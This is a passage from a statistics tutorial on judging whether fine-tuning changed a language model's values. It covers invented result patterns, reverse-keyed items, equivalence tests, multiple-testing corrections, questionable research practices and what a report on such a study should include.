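Behaviour shouldn't come last for someone who cares only about the menus. But a better menu alone doesn't show that the model cares more about animals, because the training text may just have recommended free-range eggs. Behavioural tests can also be imprecise. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. The AI scorer caused little of the noise on the self-interest questions, so asking more questions would usually help more than finding a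 better scorer.

The table adds invented results for the expensive checks.

| Invented pattern | Size against null test and control | Direction of items | Trait and bias | Proportionality | Wordings and formats | Reasoning and answer | Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear rise | No falls | Trait +0.5, bias 0 | Passes if loadings are similar | Rises in all | Agree | Better welfare for all animals on the menu | Concern for animals rose |
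| B | Clear rise | Both reverse-keyed items fall | Trait 0, bias +1 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | The model became more agreeable |
| C | Clear rise | No falls | +0.33 each, misleading | Fails: two items produce the whole rise | New farm items rise too | Agree | More free-range eggs, same fish | Concern for farm animals rose |
| D | Clear rise | Three falls | Trait +0.5, bias 0 | Fails: no single trait fits | Some items change direction | Often disagree | No clear change | Cannot tell |

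The number of checks a pattern passes does not determine the verdict. Pattern C fails an important check but still supports a real, narrower change. Pattern D passes two checks, but the researcher can say only that the average answer to these eight items rose. Testing many more items about animals would be the best way to settle it.

If the menu had stayed the same, the verdict on pattern A would be "cannot tell", because a small menu test could easily miss a modest change in behaviour. The verdict on any pattern is also "cannot tell" if the researcher has only one run before and one after.

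### How much two falling items should count

Suppose only the two reverse-keyed items fall. One explanation is that every scored answer truly rose by 0.5 and the two falls are noise. Another is that agreement with every statement rose by 1.0. The result supports whichever explanation makes it more probable.

If every scored answer truly rose by 0.5, each item has a 2.4% chance of appearing to fall with twenty runs before and after. The probability that items 7 and 8 fall while the other six rise is then

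0.024² × 0.976⁶ ≈ 0.0005

If agreement rose by 1.0, each item's true change is about four standard errors in the observed direction. The probability that all eight changes have the observed signs is then 0.9997, about 2,000 times as high as under a true rise. Even a researcher who had considered a true rise ten times as likely as a rise in agreement should now favour agreement by about 200 to 1.

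This calculation assumes that single answers to each item have a standard deviation of 0.8 and that the items' errors are independent. Shared errors can make the evidence much weaker. Suppose the change in agreement also varies with the prompt's wording, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the researcher used only one wording. An unlucky wording could then raise all the forward-keyed items and lower both reverse-keyed ones. The probability of the observed signs under a true rise would increase from 0.0005 to about 0.04, and the ratio between the two explanations would fall from 2,000 to about 25.

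The kind of shared error matters. If it moved all eight scored answers up or down together, the probability would be only about 0.003.

The signs also can't rule out a mixture. If the trait rose by 0.5 and agreement by 1.0, there would be a 95% chance of the same eight signs. The sizes of the changes help here, because the mixture predicts falls of half a point on items 7 and 8, while pattern B has falls of a full point. Pattern B's estimated trait change is 0 with a standard error of 0.10, so a true change of 0.5 is very unlikely unless the model misread those two items.

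The figure of 0.0005 is fair only because the keying singled out items 7 and 8 before anyone saw the answers. Eight items form 28 pairs, so a researcher who could have explained any pair should use the probability that some pair falls, which is 28 × 0.0005, or 1.4%. The suggestion that pattern D reflects a concern about money has this problem.

### Claims that nothing changed

These verdicts include claims that the control's score, the trait in pattern B, and six of the items in pattern C did not change. A test that finds no significant difference can't establish such claims, because a study with too few runs would also find none. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

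An *equivalence test* asks whether the data rule out every change large enough to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest change of interest, Δ, and runs two one-sided tests. If d is the observed change and SE its standard error, the change is statistically equivalent to zero at the 5% level when

(d + Δ) / SE > 1.645 and (d − Δ) / SE < −1.645

The first test rejects a fall of Δ or more and the second rejects a rise of Δ or more. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. (These cut-offs assume normal errors. With few observations, the t distribution gives slightly larger ones.)

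An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. The table shows invented results for the scale score, with Δ set at 0.25.

| Runs before and after | Observed change | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent to zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 | yes | no | The score changed |
| 20 | 0.02 | −0.13 to 0.17 | no | yes | No change large enough to matter |
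| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | yes | yes | A real but trivial change |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.16 to 1.16 | no | no | Cannot tell |

The situation in the third row is common with language models because it is easy to collect more answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, an effect far too small to matter would still differ significantly from chance, so the paper used equivalence tests.

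In pattern C, the average change of the six unmoved items has a 90% interval of −0.17 to 0.17, which rules out a change of 0.25. But the interval for the fish item alone is −0.42 to 0.42. The researcher can say that the model's concern for the other animals did not rise much on average, but not that its concern for fish stayed the same. An 80% chance of ruling out a change of 0.25 on one item would require about 175 runs before and 175 after, according to Lakens's formula, assuming the item's true change is zero.

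Choosing Δ is the hard part. When no theory says which effects matter, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This works poorly for language models, because Δ would keep shrinking as the researcher collected more samples. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had a better reason for its limit of five percentage points. Its two groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, so a five-point difference within a group would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. It also repeated the test with limits of three and seven points.

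For a value scale, the best Δ would be the smallest score change that goes with a noticeable change in behaviour. Researchers rarely know what that is, so they may have to use half the rise they expect. They should choose Δ before seeing the results. Riesthuis reviewed studies that set a smallest effect of interest and found that many did not justify it properly and that some chose it after collecting the data.

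Another option is to report the smallest Δ that the data can rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but warns that this bound only excludes larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence. It treats a very wide bound as inconclusive.

### How the checks can mislead

Seven checks, each with several versions, give a researcher a lot of freedom to find the desired answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports a simulation that tested whether irrelevant numbers pull a model's estimates towards them, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so someone could have picked a few combinations that agreed and presented them as a robust finding.

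The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) objects that anyone can run a released model before registering. Fine-tuning studies partly avoid this problem if the researchers register before training, because the fine-tuned model doesn't exist yet. They should also register the number of training runs, because otherwise they could train ten copies and report only the best one.

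Testing many items without correction is another easy mistake. If none of eight independent items changed, there is a 34% chance that at least one will appear to have changed at the 5% level. On a 40-item questionnaire where nothing changed, we should expect two such false positives. *Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the items it flags, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains.

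*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on data with planted effects. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the effects, but a much smaller share of its findings were real. It therefore seems better suited to choosing items for follow-up than to concluding that an item reversed.

The correction has to cover every test the researcher ran. When *evalci* (2026) ranked nine models, it corrected for all 36 pairs, although it highlighted only the eight adjacent pairs. Researchers can also overcorrect on purpose. Nagy, Hergert and colleagues (2025), in *Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology*, describe someone who uses a strict correction to "prove" that an association does not exist. A developer who wanted to show that fine-tuning had no side effects could do the same.

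Dropping inconsistent items is worse, because it removes the evidence. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, point out that researchers can score a ten-item scale in 1,023 ways by choosing which items to add up. An eight-item scale has 255 such subsets. In pattern D, some of them show a rise of two points and others a fall of one. In pattern B, dropping the two reverse-keyed items would hide the bias.

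The usual statistics encourage this. In *Alpha Inflation?*, Kopalle and Lehmann found in simulations that keeping only the items that correlate well can substantially inflate Cronbach's alpha, especially in small samples. In *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) found more published alphas at exactly 0.70, the usual threshold, than legitimate practices could explain.

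Researchers are likely to remove reverse-keyed items first. In a survey about a hair-styling robot, *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (2025) traced the low alphas on its three-item scales to the one reverse-worded item in each. Deleting that item would have made the scales look more reliable. Flake and Fried recommend deciding in advance on the rules for removing items.

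A scale can also have too few items to start with. If each item were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of eight would move in the same direction 7% of the time. Kaplan similarly criticizes a well-known test of emergent misalignment because it has only eight independent questions, however many answers researchers collect.

Finally, a failed check does not prove that nothing changed. Suppose each of the seven checks wrongly fails 5% of real changes, independently of the others. A researcher who required a model to pass all seven would reject about 30% of real changes. Someone who wanted to deny a change could keep adding checks until one failed.

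### What to publish

Readers can repeat most of these checks if they have the item answers, but papers often leave out much more basic information. Flake and Fried cite a review of 433 scales in psychology articles, in which 19% appeared without the number of items. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to archive exact prompts and raw outputs, along with the model version and the date. A report that claims a change in a model's values should include:

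- the wording and keying of every item, with its average answer and standard deviation before, after and under the control intervention
- the number of runs, wordings and training runs, including any training runs left out of the results
- the model version, dates, prompts, temperature, order of the options and reasoning setting
- the results of the null test, and the smallest change the study could reliably detect
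- every check the researchers ran, which ones they planned before training, and how they corrected for multiple tests
- any item they dropped or reworded, the reason, and the scale score with and without it
- for each claim of no change, the value of Δ and when they chose it
- the raw answers, including refusals and invalid ones, and any written reasoning
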